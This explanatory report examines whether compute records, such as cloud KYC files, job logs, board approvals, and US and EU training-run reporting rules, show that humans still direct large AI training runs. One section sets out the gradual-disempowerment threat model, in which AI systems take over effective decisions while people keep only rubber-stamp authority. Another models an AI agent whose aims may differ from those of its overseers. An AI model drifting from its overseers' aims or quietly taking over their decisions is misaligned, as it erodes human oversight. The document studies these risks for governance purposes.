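# Records of who starts and approves large computing workloads, as evidence of human direction over compute

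## What does it mean for a person to direct a large computation?

Compute is the processing capacity that people use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and also the amount of that capacity a task uses. Large uses of compute leave records, such as contracts with the companies that rent out chips, reports to governments, usage accounts, job logs and sign-offs. These records can help show how far people still decide what the largest computers do, which is harder to determine now that AI systems can start computing jobs themselves. A workload is a piece of computing work with a defined purpose. Human direction over compute is the degree to which people's informed decisions determine which workloads run, at what scale and for what purpose.

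A workload's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip performs each second. Developers run their largest workloads on specialised chips, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. They keep tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

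Much of that power goes into inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs for its users. The rest goes into research, including training runs, which use data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour. Researchers also carry out many smaller experiments around each big run. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, can launch any of these workloads.

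### Owning chips and choosing workloads

In AI, the company that owns a computer is often not the one that decides what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips and matches workloads to the chips that suit them best, so the customer chooses the workload. Epoch AI also describes an arrangement in which outside investors pay up front for infrastructure that Anthropic leases and recover their money over time. These investors may have no part in deciding what the chips compute.

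Owning computing hardware does give a company some power over the customers who rent it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). An owner can decline to rent out more capacity, but it does not choose which experiments its customers run.

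The division is harder for outsiders to see when a developer belongs to the company that owns its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the use of between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its range for Meta's AI laboratory is proportionally about as wide. Epoch AI attributes the width of these ranges to uncertainty over how the two parent companies divide their chips among their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other AI work. Even a perfect register of chip owners would not reduce that uncertainty.

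### One training run, from budget to shutdown

Suppose a developer wants to train a new flagship model with 10^26 FLOP, the line at which a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting duty. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns such a number into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

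Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. On Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the run needs about 94 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $190 million, and on 50,000 chips it lasts eleven weeks. But Denain and Wu allow utilisation in the main phase of training to vary from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost anywhere from about $120 million to $560 million. An invoice and a FLOP count can therefore record the same workload, but converting between them requires facts that an outsider seldom has.

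Firms differ, but the decisions behind such a run usually start with an annual compute budget, which executives propose and a board of directors approves or sends back. Who sits on that board is also on record. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and a company of the seven co-founders whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share has any economic rights. Board minutes and planning papers record the budget but stay inside the firm. If the firm is listed, totals also appear in its public filings. The budget sets an overall sum and may not mention any particular run.

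Companies can reserve chips years before they use them. According to Forlini, Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, under contracts that begin between 2026 and 2031, some lasting up to 20 years. Executives sign these contracts, and the supplier keeps a customer file. An executive who signs a 20-year contract is not approving the workloads that will run in its ninth year, because nobody has designed them yet.

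Researchers design the run, and they try out ideas at small scale before they commit to a large one. Epoch AI notes that developers often call these trials derisking runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Design work leaves plentiful records, scattered across code repositories, experiment logs, design documents and chat messages, but these may also reflect choices that software made. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and describes ways in which AI systems could take on work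 at every stage. A research lead who approves the final design may be approving many small choices that people never discussed in a meeting.

Launching the job may be the least important decision in directing a large computation, although it looks the most like one. An engineer, or an agent with the right permissions, submits the job to a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. Some firms may require approval first. The log then shows a login, a time and a number of chips, though the login may be a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Other software can also help determine where the job runs. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built a layer that assigns workloads to chips across its cloud providers.

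Over eleven weeks, some of the 50,000 chips will fail. When they do, the job stops, and the software can restart it without human approval from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. One human decision may then produce dozens of start events in the log, nearly all under a service account, so counting starts would wrongly suggest that software directed the project.

Once a run is under way, the remaining choice is whether to continue or stop it. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large run is tricky and relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Engineers watch whether the model's errors keep falling, and a manager may weigh the results so far against other uses for the chips. At $2 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day, so taking time to decide costs money. The log records a stop but usually not a decision to continue, so a reader of the records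 cannot tell a team that reviewed the run each morning and let it proceed from a team that never reviewed it.

### Four decision steps

Economists took decisions apart in this way long before anyone trained a large model. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the decision process of an organisation into four steps:

- initiation, the generation of proposals for using resources and structuring contracts;
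- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the execution of the ratified decisions;
- monitoring, the measurement of how well the decision-makers performed, and the rewards that follow.

They group initiation and implementation as decision management, since the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that wherever the people who manage a decision do not bear most of its financial consequences, the organisations that survive will give management and control to different people. They find this pattern in large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits. These organisations generally have a hierarchy, in which higher levels ratify and monitor what lower levels propose, and a board at the top that can hire and fire. Auditors apply the same idea when they advise that whoever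 sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

The training run fits this scheme if decisions can be nested within one another. The board ratifies a budget, a research director ratifies a run within that budget, and an engineer settles on a restart policy within that run. Each decision has its own initiation and monitoring. In Fama and Jensen's sense, monitoring the run would mean assessing whether the people who proposed it had judged well. An engineer who watches an error curve is still implementing the run.

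Fama and Jensen argue that complex organisations delegate because the relevant knowledge is spread over many people and hard to pass on, so it makes sense for those who have it to make the proposals. Giving control to other people then guards against proposals that serve the proposer. This protects those who bear the profits and losses, but Fama and Jensen do not claim that it protects the public. A record that names one person as proposer and another as approver also does not establish that the approver examined anything.

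### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how that second name can come to mean very little. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at the outset. With probability E the superior learns what every project would yield, and with probability e the subordinate does. Each can raise their own probability through effort, which they would rather avoid. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.

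She is free to refuse. She accepts, because some of the alternatives would do her serious harm and she cannot tell which, while his proposal is better for her than doing nothing. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

and the middle term is the rubber stamp, an approval given without an examination that could have led to refusal or change. Say the superior is informed one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten. She then makes the choice herself in 20% of cases, passes his proposal unexamined in 72%, and nothing goes ahead in the other 8%. Of the approvals on file, 78% are rubber stamps, and they carry the same signature as the rest.

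In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever holds the information in effect decides, even though nobody is lazy or deceived. A superior without the information keeps the right to refuse a proposal, but it makes no sense for her to use it. Overload and urgency both lower E, the probability that she is informed. (Careless approval also has psychological causes.) As E falls, the subordinate works harder because his proposals are more likely to pass. Aghion and Tirole treat this gain in initiative as a real benefit that a superior may sensibly give up some control to get.

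Two refinements are relevant to training runs. An uninformed superior can still benefit from her right to refuse if she can verify evidence once she sees it, because she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the project is not one of the harmful ones. In some organisations, the subordinate can begin without permission and the superior can still stop the work later, but stopping it causes a loss, so she will step in only when the harm exceeds that loss. She might hardly ever step in on a run that costs $2.4 million a day and has already taken months of work.

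The algebra also applies if the subordinate is an AI agent that has read every experiment log and proposes the next run to a busy research lead. In that case, α expresses how well the agent's aims match the lead's. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and having informed control over it, and they warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. That loss would lower E. They also identify factors that could have the opposite effect, since AI systems leave extensive logs and could free people's time for review.

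### Signatures without influence

When this gap between right and influence spreads across a whole society, it becomes what Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another, people gradually lose their place in economic decisions, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. In this account, the drift is effectively irreversible and doesn't require anyone to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable, yet people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For compute, that would mean boards still meet and executives still sign off, but neither has much effect on what runs. Delegation alone is weak evidence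 of permanent disempowerment because, as the same work notes, people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change objectives and rules, and disempowerment is permanent only if they lose all realistic means of restoring their influence.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he labels "very rough", doubts that the argument works without misalignment, meaning AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people they serve. If the systems are aligned, he argues, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were losing control, would have strong reasons to listen, and would be few enough to make a deal with each other. Most other people might well lose influence to those few, so the danger would be concentrated human power. He also denies that handing over decisions is bad in itself, because aligned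 AI could be more competent and better motivated than people, and refusing to hand over to it might be a grave mistake.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Davidson argues that α, the probability that the subordinate's preferred choice is also the superior's, can be high, and that when it is close to 1 the superior loses almost nothing by rubber-stamping. That is a fair point, so a low rate of human examination does not by itself show harm. But his reply relies heavily on the advisers, and an executive who cannot check what an adviser tells her is still taking a suggestion on trust. α is also hard to observe from outside, whereas it is sometimes possible to find out whether an approver had the relevant facts and ever refused. Records of compute can help with that narrower question, but they cannot settle whether the delegation was wise.

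### What to ask of a record

Four questions apply to any such record, whether a cloud provider, a government or a scheduler produced it.

A record may identify a company, a beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the company), an employee, a service account or a chip. A contract in a company's name shows that somebody there had the authority to sign, but it doesn't show who wanted the training run.

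Records differ in which decision step they show. A job log shows implementation and sometimes initiation, and a sign-off form shows ratification. Monitoring is the step most likely to leave no trace, because continuing a run requires no entry.

The value of these records as evidence also depends on what share of compute they cover. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of its research spending, as in 2024, even a perfect record of those runs would cover only about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute.

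A record that only its author can inspect is about as credible as the author's word. A developer can rewrite its own log, whereas a supplier's invoice involves a second party with an interest in the amount.

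## What do identity checks on cloud customers record?

A cloud provider can identify its customer before any workload runs, which gives outsiders a record that the customer did not write. Banks already do this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify and verify their customers and keep the evidence. The US government has proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing. Its main concern was hackers, and the required records would cover names, addresses and payments but contain little about who decided what to run.

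### From hackers to AI training

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order invoked emergency economic powers to deal with cyberattacks from abroad. Attackers could rent a server from a US company, use it and move to another before investigators caught up. If they rented through a foreign reseller, there might be no record of their identity. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers.

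President Joe Biden extended the plan to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of his Executive Order 14110 called for a report whenever a foreign person rents computing from a US provider to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) called for foreign resellers to verify identities as well. (The same order also set reporting duties for developers themselves.)

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule that would implement both orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, published it on 29 January 2024. The rule has not taken effect, so providers would have the duties below only if it did.

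### Opening an account

The draft rule covers any US person who offers IaaS, including a company that only resells it. Free trials and rentals of whole physical machines count as IaaS. A US provider's foreign subsidiary does not count as a US provider. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many telecommunications resellers also resell computing.

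Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program describing how it collects, verifies and stores identifying information. Providers could check documents, use other evidence or do both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about each foreign customer's true identity. They would also have to specify in the program when they refuse an account, allow restricted use while checks continue, and close an account they cannot verify.

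For a foreign customer, the provider would collect at least:

- the full legal name of a person, or every name under which a business has operated;
- an address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction under whose law it exists;
- the names of the company's beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
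- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

This is more than providers usually ask for. Companies that commented on the 2021 order told BIS that practices varied, but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method. Still, nothing on the list describes a workload. The IP log comes closest, because it grows as the customer uses the account, but BIS wanted it to check that the same person still owns or controls the account.

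BIS defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. If a company has four equal shareholders, all of them meet the ownership test, but if it has five, none do, and only the control test can identify a beneficial owner. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean. It might cover only the person who can replace the board, or it might include a chief executive, in which case the identity record would sometimes name someone who also approves compute budgets.

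The rule does not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A US person is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law or anyone located in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but their accounts would be exempt unless a foreign individual held a quarter of either company or had substantial control over it. This exemption is a larger gap in the evidence of human direction over compute than any field missing from the records, because it leaves out some of the biggest users.

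Providers would keep each file for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and would limit access to staff who needed it. Once a year, each provider would send the Commerce Department a certification with its procedures, its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts that it had failed to verify. The government would not hold the files, so investigators who wanted a particular customer's name would have to request it.

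Foreign resellers would run their own identification programs and keep their customers' names themselves. The US provider would collect a description of each reseller's program and give it to the department within 10 days of a request. It would end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a failure.

### Reporting a foreign training run

The draft would also require a US provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would have 15 days from the transaction, or from when it knew of it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring obvious signs. Foreign resellers would report to the US provider, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

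BIS gives an example in which a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign company, then learns during training that the model will be more capable than planned. The transaction becomes reportable at that point. In another example, the US company pays for part of an investment with computing credits and has reason to believe the foreign company will spend them on a large model.

Each report would repeat the customer's identifying details and add the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the measures that protect the model's parameters, and any serious security incidents of the past four years. It would also give the location "from which the training request originates", which does not identify a person. The draft contains no compute threshold, because BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Until it did, Executive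 Order 14110 applied a provisional test of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

A report would not give the government a say in whether the run went ahead. The Secretary could separately ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons with a pattern of malicious use, but the draft text gives providers at least 180 days to act on such a measure. That is longer than the training run described earlier, which lasts 11 weeks on 50,000 chips.

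### What survived the 2025 rescission

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (2023) but left Executive Order 13984 (2021) in place. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, extends the underlying emergency for another year. It lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under that emergency and notes that the 2023 order is no longer in force.

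The Commerce Department can therefore still require US providers, including US resellers, to verify foreign customers and keep records of them. The order that supported the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers is no longer in force, so those parts of the draft would probably need a new legal basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department appears not to have issued a final version, and in 2026 BIS turned to its export-control powers instead.

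### Scope, cost and privacy

Providers disliked the draft, and i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the definition of an IaaS product was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. That is an overstatement, since the definition requires that customers can run their own software. But BIS also wrote that the definition would cover content delivery networks, proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into addresses, and customers do not obviously run their own software on any of these. BIS deliberately chose a broad definition because attackers use many kinds of service. A rule concerned only with large AI workloads could be much narrower.

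Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a law firm's summary, reports the argument that AI developers acting in good faith would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. Some companies wanted the department to drop the disclosure requirements, while others asked for a narrower scope. BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper figure assumes that all 1,837 companies come under the rule and that each opens 1,000 covered accounts a year. BIS allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time, worth $39, for each new account. That cost may matter to a company selling $5 servers, but it is negligible beside a $190 million training run. Twenty minutes is also very little time to trace the ownership of a company that wants to hide it.

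As early as 2021, commenters asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the data it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It also left out national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify, and proposed encryption and other limits on access. The IP log still poses a privacy difficulty because it is the item most likely to help an investigator work out who started a job, but it also reveals the most about when and where a customer's employees work.

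i2Coalition's other complaint was that BIS had offered no substantial evidence that the rule would work. BIS conceded that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. Some commenters had already warned it that capable attackers know how to get past identity checks.

### How identity checks perform in practice

The best evidence on that point comes from another industry, corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. International standards require them to establish who those clients are. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) tested whether they do. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They randomly varied the messages. Some came from a supposed client in a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand, and others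 from one whose background suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

In 48% of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay more made them considerably less likely to ask for certified documents.

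The researchers measured replies to a first email, and some of the lax providers might have asked for documents before completing a sale. A cloud company renting out 50,000 chips could lose a great deal of money if the customer doesn't pay, so it has far more reason to investigate that customer than a small firm that sells companies by email. Small resellers of computing are more like those firms, and under the BIS draft they would do much of the checking.

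A shell company is a real company with genuine registration papers, so a large cloud provider that checks them carefully will correctly conclude that the customer exists, but may still not know who controls it. The requirement to identify beneficial owners is meant to solve this, but the provider would often have to rely on what the customer tells it or on the work of the firm that set up the company.

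### Limiting the checks to large workloads

Under two other proposals, providers would have asked fewer customers more relevant questions. One is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposes a KYC duty that applies only above a compute threshold. The government would keep adjusting the threshold so that it covered only the most advanced AI development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argue that rented compute is easier to control precisely than exported chips, since a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. The threshold answers most of the objections about scope. It also makes a provider's file on a customer more informative, because only very large users would have one, so its existence is some evidence about the workload.

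California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went further. It would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second whenever a customer, foreign or American, used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time before the customer used that much compute again. It would also have had to log IP addresses and access times, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's workloads promptly.

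A file under the BIS draft mainly describes a customer at the time it opens an account. The Californian file would have been close to a record of initiation, because it would have gained an entry for each large use, with a stated reason. But the stated reason comes from whoever deals with the cloud provider, who may work in purchasing and know little about the research.

A threshold based on cluster speed may also miss clusters capable of very large runs. The 50,000 Nvidia H800 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak of about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly half the Californian threshold, although counting their faster low-precision arithmetic would bring them very near it. A cluster of only those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 11 weeks, and the duty still might not apply.

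### Identity conditions on exported chips

While the customer-identification draft stalled, similar questions came up in export controls. An early example is BIS's January 2025 rule on chip manufacturing, which came with a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rule covers chip factories, packaging companies and chip designers, so its records show who had a chip made but not who computes with it.

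A year later, a BIS rule addressed remote users. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, allows case-by-case licensing of Nvidia H200 chips and less powerful ones for China and Macau. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out barred users, such as military ones. It must also list the intended remote users who are based in, or belong to groups headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the parameters of models trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. This condition covers the trained model as well as the customer, and the 2024 draft had no equivalent.

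In November 2026, BIS announced an interim final rule aimed at companies that avoid chip controls by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule is intended to treat remote access to chips like physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

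Under a rule now in force, a data centre operator has to establish where its larger customers' parent companies are based to find out whether it needs a licence. The rule controls chips and does not impose a general duty to identify customers. Operators can stop tracing ownership at a parent company, whereas the 2024 draft would have required them to trace it to an individual.

### A subsidiary, a reseller and an agent

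Suppose a robotics group in Oslo has a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary rents 20,000 chips from a Singaporean reseller, which holds an account with a US cloud provider. The group's founder owns 60% of the parent company, which owns all of the subsidiary. The group's research director approves a large training run. An employee asks an AI agent to settle the remaining details and start the run, and the agent submits the job under a service account.

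If the 2024 draft were in force with both its original legal bases, the records would name these parties as follows.

| Party | US provider's customer file | Reseller's customer file | Report on the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Named as the customer | Keeps the file | Sends the report to the provider |
| Subsidiary | Absent | Named as the customer | Named as the customer |
| Parent company | Absent | Only if ownership papers mention it | No field for it |
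| Founder | Absent | Named as a beneficial owner | Named as the ultimate beneficial owner |
| Research director | Absent | Absent, unless she has "substantial control" of the subsidiary | The same |
| Employee | Absent | Only if the account uses his email address or telephone number | The same |
| AI agent | Absent | At most an IP address and a time | The same |

The US provider would learn the subsidiary's name only if the run was large enough to report. Otherwise, its file would describe only a reseller in Singapore. The founder appears in more records than anyone else in the group, although he may not have known about the run. If the agent runs on a rented server, its IP address belongs to a data centre, and the log may look the same as if an ordinary script had started the job.

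The customer file would be identical whether the research director spent a week on the design and sent it back twice, clicked "approve" between meetings, or never saw the run because the agent misunderstood the employee and started it. An investigator can use the file to find the right company and then request its job logs and approval records, provided that the file still exists and the reseller did its checks properly.

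These schemes record some approvals, but not of individual workloads. A provider that opens an account accepts a customer. BIS officials who grant an export licence give a full approval, since they have evidence to examine and the right to refuse, but the customer may then run thousands of workloads that the officials never see. The 2024 draft would require a named human approver in only one case, which is not a training run. A provider could avoid the identification duties by setting up a program to deter abuse of its services, but the board, one of its committees or a designated senior manager would have to approve the initial written program.

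## What do reporting rules for large training runs record?

The cloud draft covered only foreign customers, so it would have exempted most large American developers. Other rules cover developers directly, whether they rent or own their chips, and usually apply only above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. These rules produce evidence that a company has trained, or plans to train, a very large model. None requires the company to name the person who authorised the run or to describe what part AI systems played in starting it.

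### The 10^26 line

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful general-purpose models. The reports had to cover:

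- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber security around it;
- who owned and who possessed the model's parameters, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company did in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power.

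Section 4.2(b) set provisional thresholds, which applied until the department chose its own. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone make a biological weapon. The order also covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

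### Quarterly notices to the Commerce Department

BIS collected the first answers through a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a cluster above the reporting threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After its last such notice, the company would confirm each quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing to report. The proposal raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement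 that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

Of everything in these rules, the six-month forecast came closest to recording the initiation of a run. A series of quarterly forecasts would have shown when a company first planned a run and whether the plan grew, shrank or disappeared. But a company could have honestly omitted a run from its forecasts. If it filed on 15 April, decided on 1 May to start a four-week run and finished it by the end of the month, BIS would have learned of the run from the notice due on 15 July.

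BIS's questions had to address the topics in the executive order, and BIS could add others. So it could have asked who approved a run, but the draft did not require it to. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both the survey and the proposal. The Defense Production Act is still law, and BIS had cited the Act's power to gather information for studies of industry, so a later president could probably restart the reports without Congress.

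### How to count a training run

A developer can estimate the size of a run from its design. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the total is about

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 FLOP after roughly 16.7 trillion tokens. Many models are not dense and use only some of their parameters on each token. If the same model used a tenth of them, the same text would take about 10^25 FLOP.

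The second method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation. It reaches 10^23 operations in 42 minutes, 10^25 in just under three days, and 10^26 in about 29 days. At the 15% to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu allow for the main phase of training, reaching 10^26 would take between 33 and 77 days. The cluster's peak speed is 10^20 operations per second, the order's threshold for clusters, so a cluster at that threshold would take roughly a month to reach the order's threshold for models.

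A company can apply the first formula before training begins, using its design documents. The second formula requires job logs or invoices from the run, and its total includes work that the chips repeated after a failure. If the two totals differ by much more than this repeated work can explain, either a figure is wrong or the chips also did something else. Totals can also differ because companies count operations differently, so BIS's draft specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have reported half the total.

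The first formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its parameters to do better. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and some attempts never lead to an adjustment. As the reinforcement learning stage grows, a count based on training text alone becomes less reliable.

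### Notifying the European Commission

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 of its AI Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk, meaning it could do widespread harm because of its abilities or reach.

The company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market under its own name must notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, the notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or "it becomes known" that it will. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP knows from the first formula that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks would normally start before training does. The company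 can argue in the notice that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

The EU's rules are the only ones now in force or adopted that require a developer to notify a government that a particular model has crossed a compute threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A company could explain in this documentation what part AI agents played in designing or launching the run, but the FAQ does not list this among the contents.

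Under the guidelines, a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, though there can be exceptions. They also make someone who modifies another company's model responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market got two extra years to comply. Enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU also amended the Act in 2026. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) series, updated in October 2026.

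A developer may show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, which comes closer than the notice to identifying responsible people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must describe this division in its published or filed safety framework, and give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing resources and access to information. Access to information matters for human direction because uninformed superiors tend to approve proposals without scrutiny. But the owner of a risk may not be the person who authorises training, and a standing division of roles does not record individual runs.

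### Three American state laws

California was the first US state to enact such a law, with Senate Bill 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois adopted Public Act 104-0538, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026.

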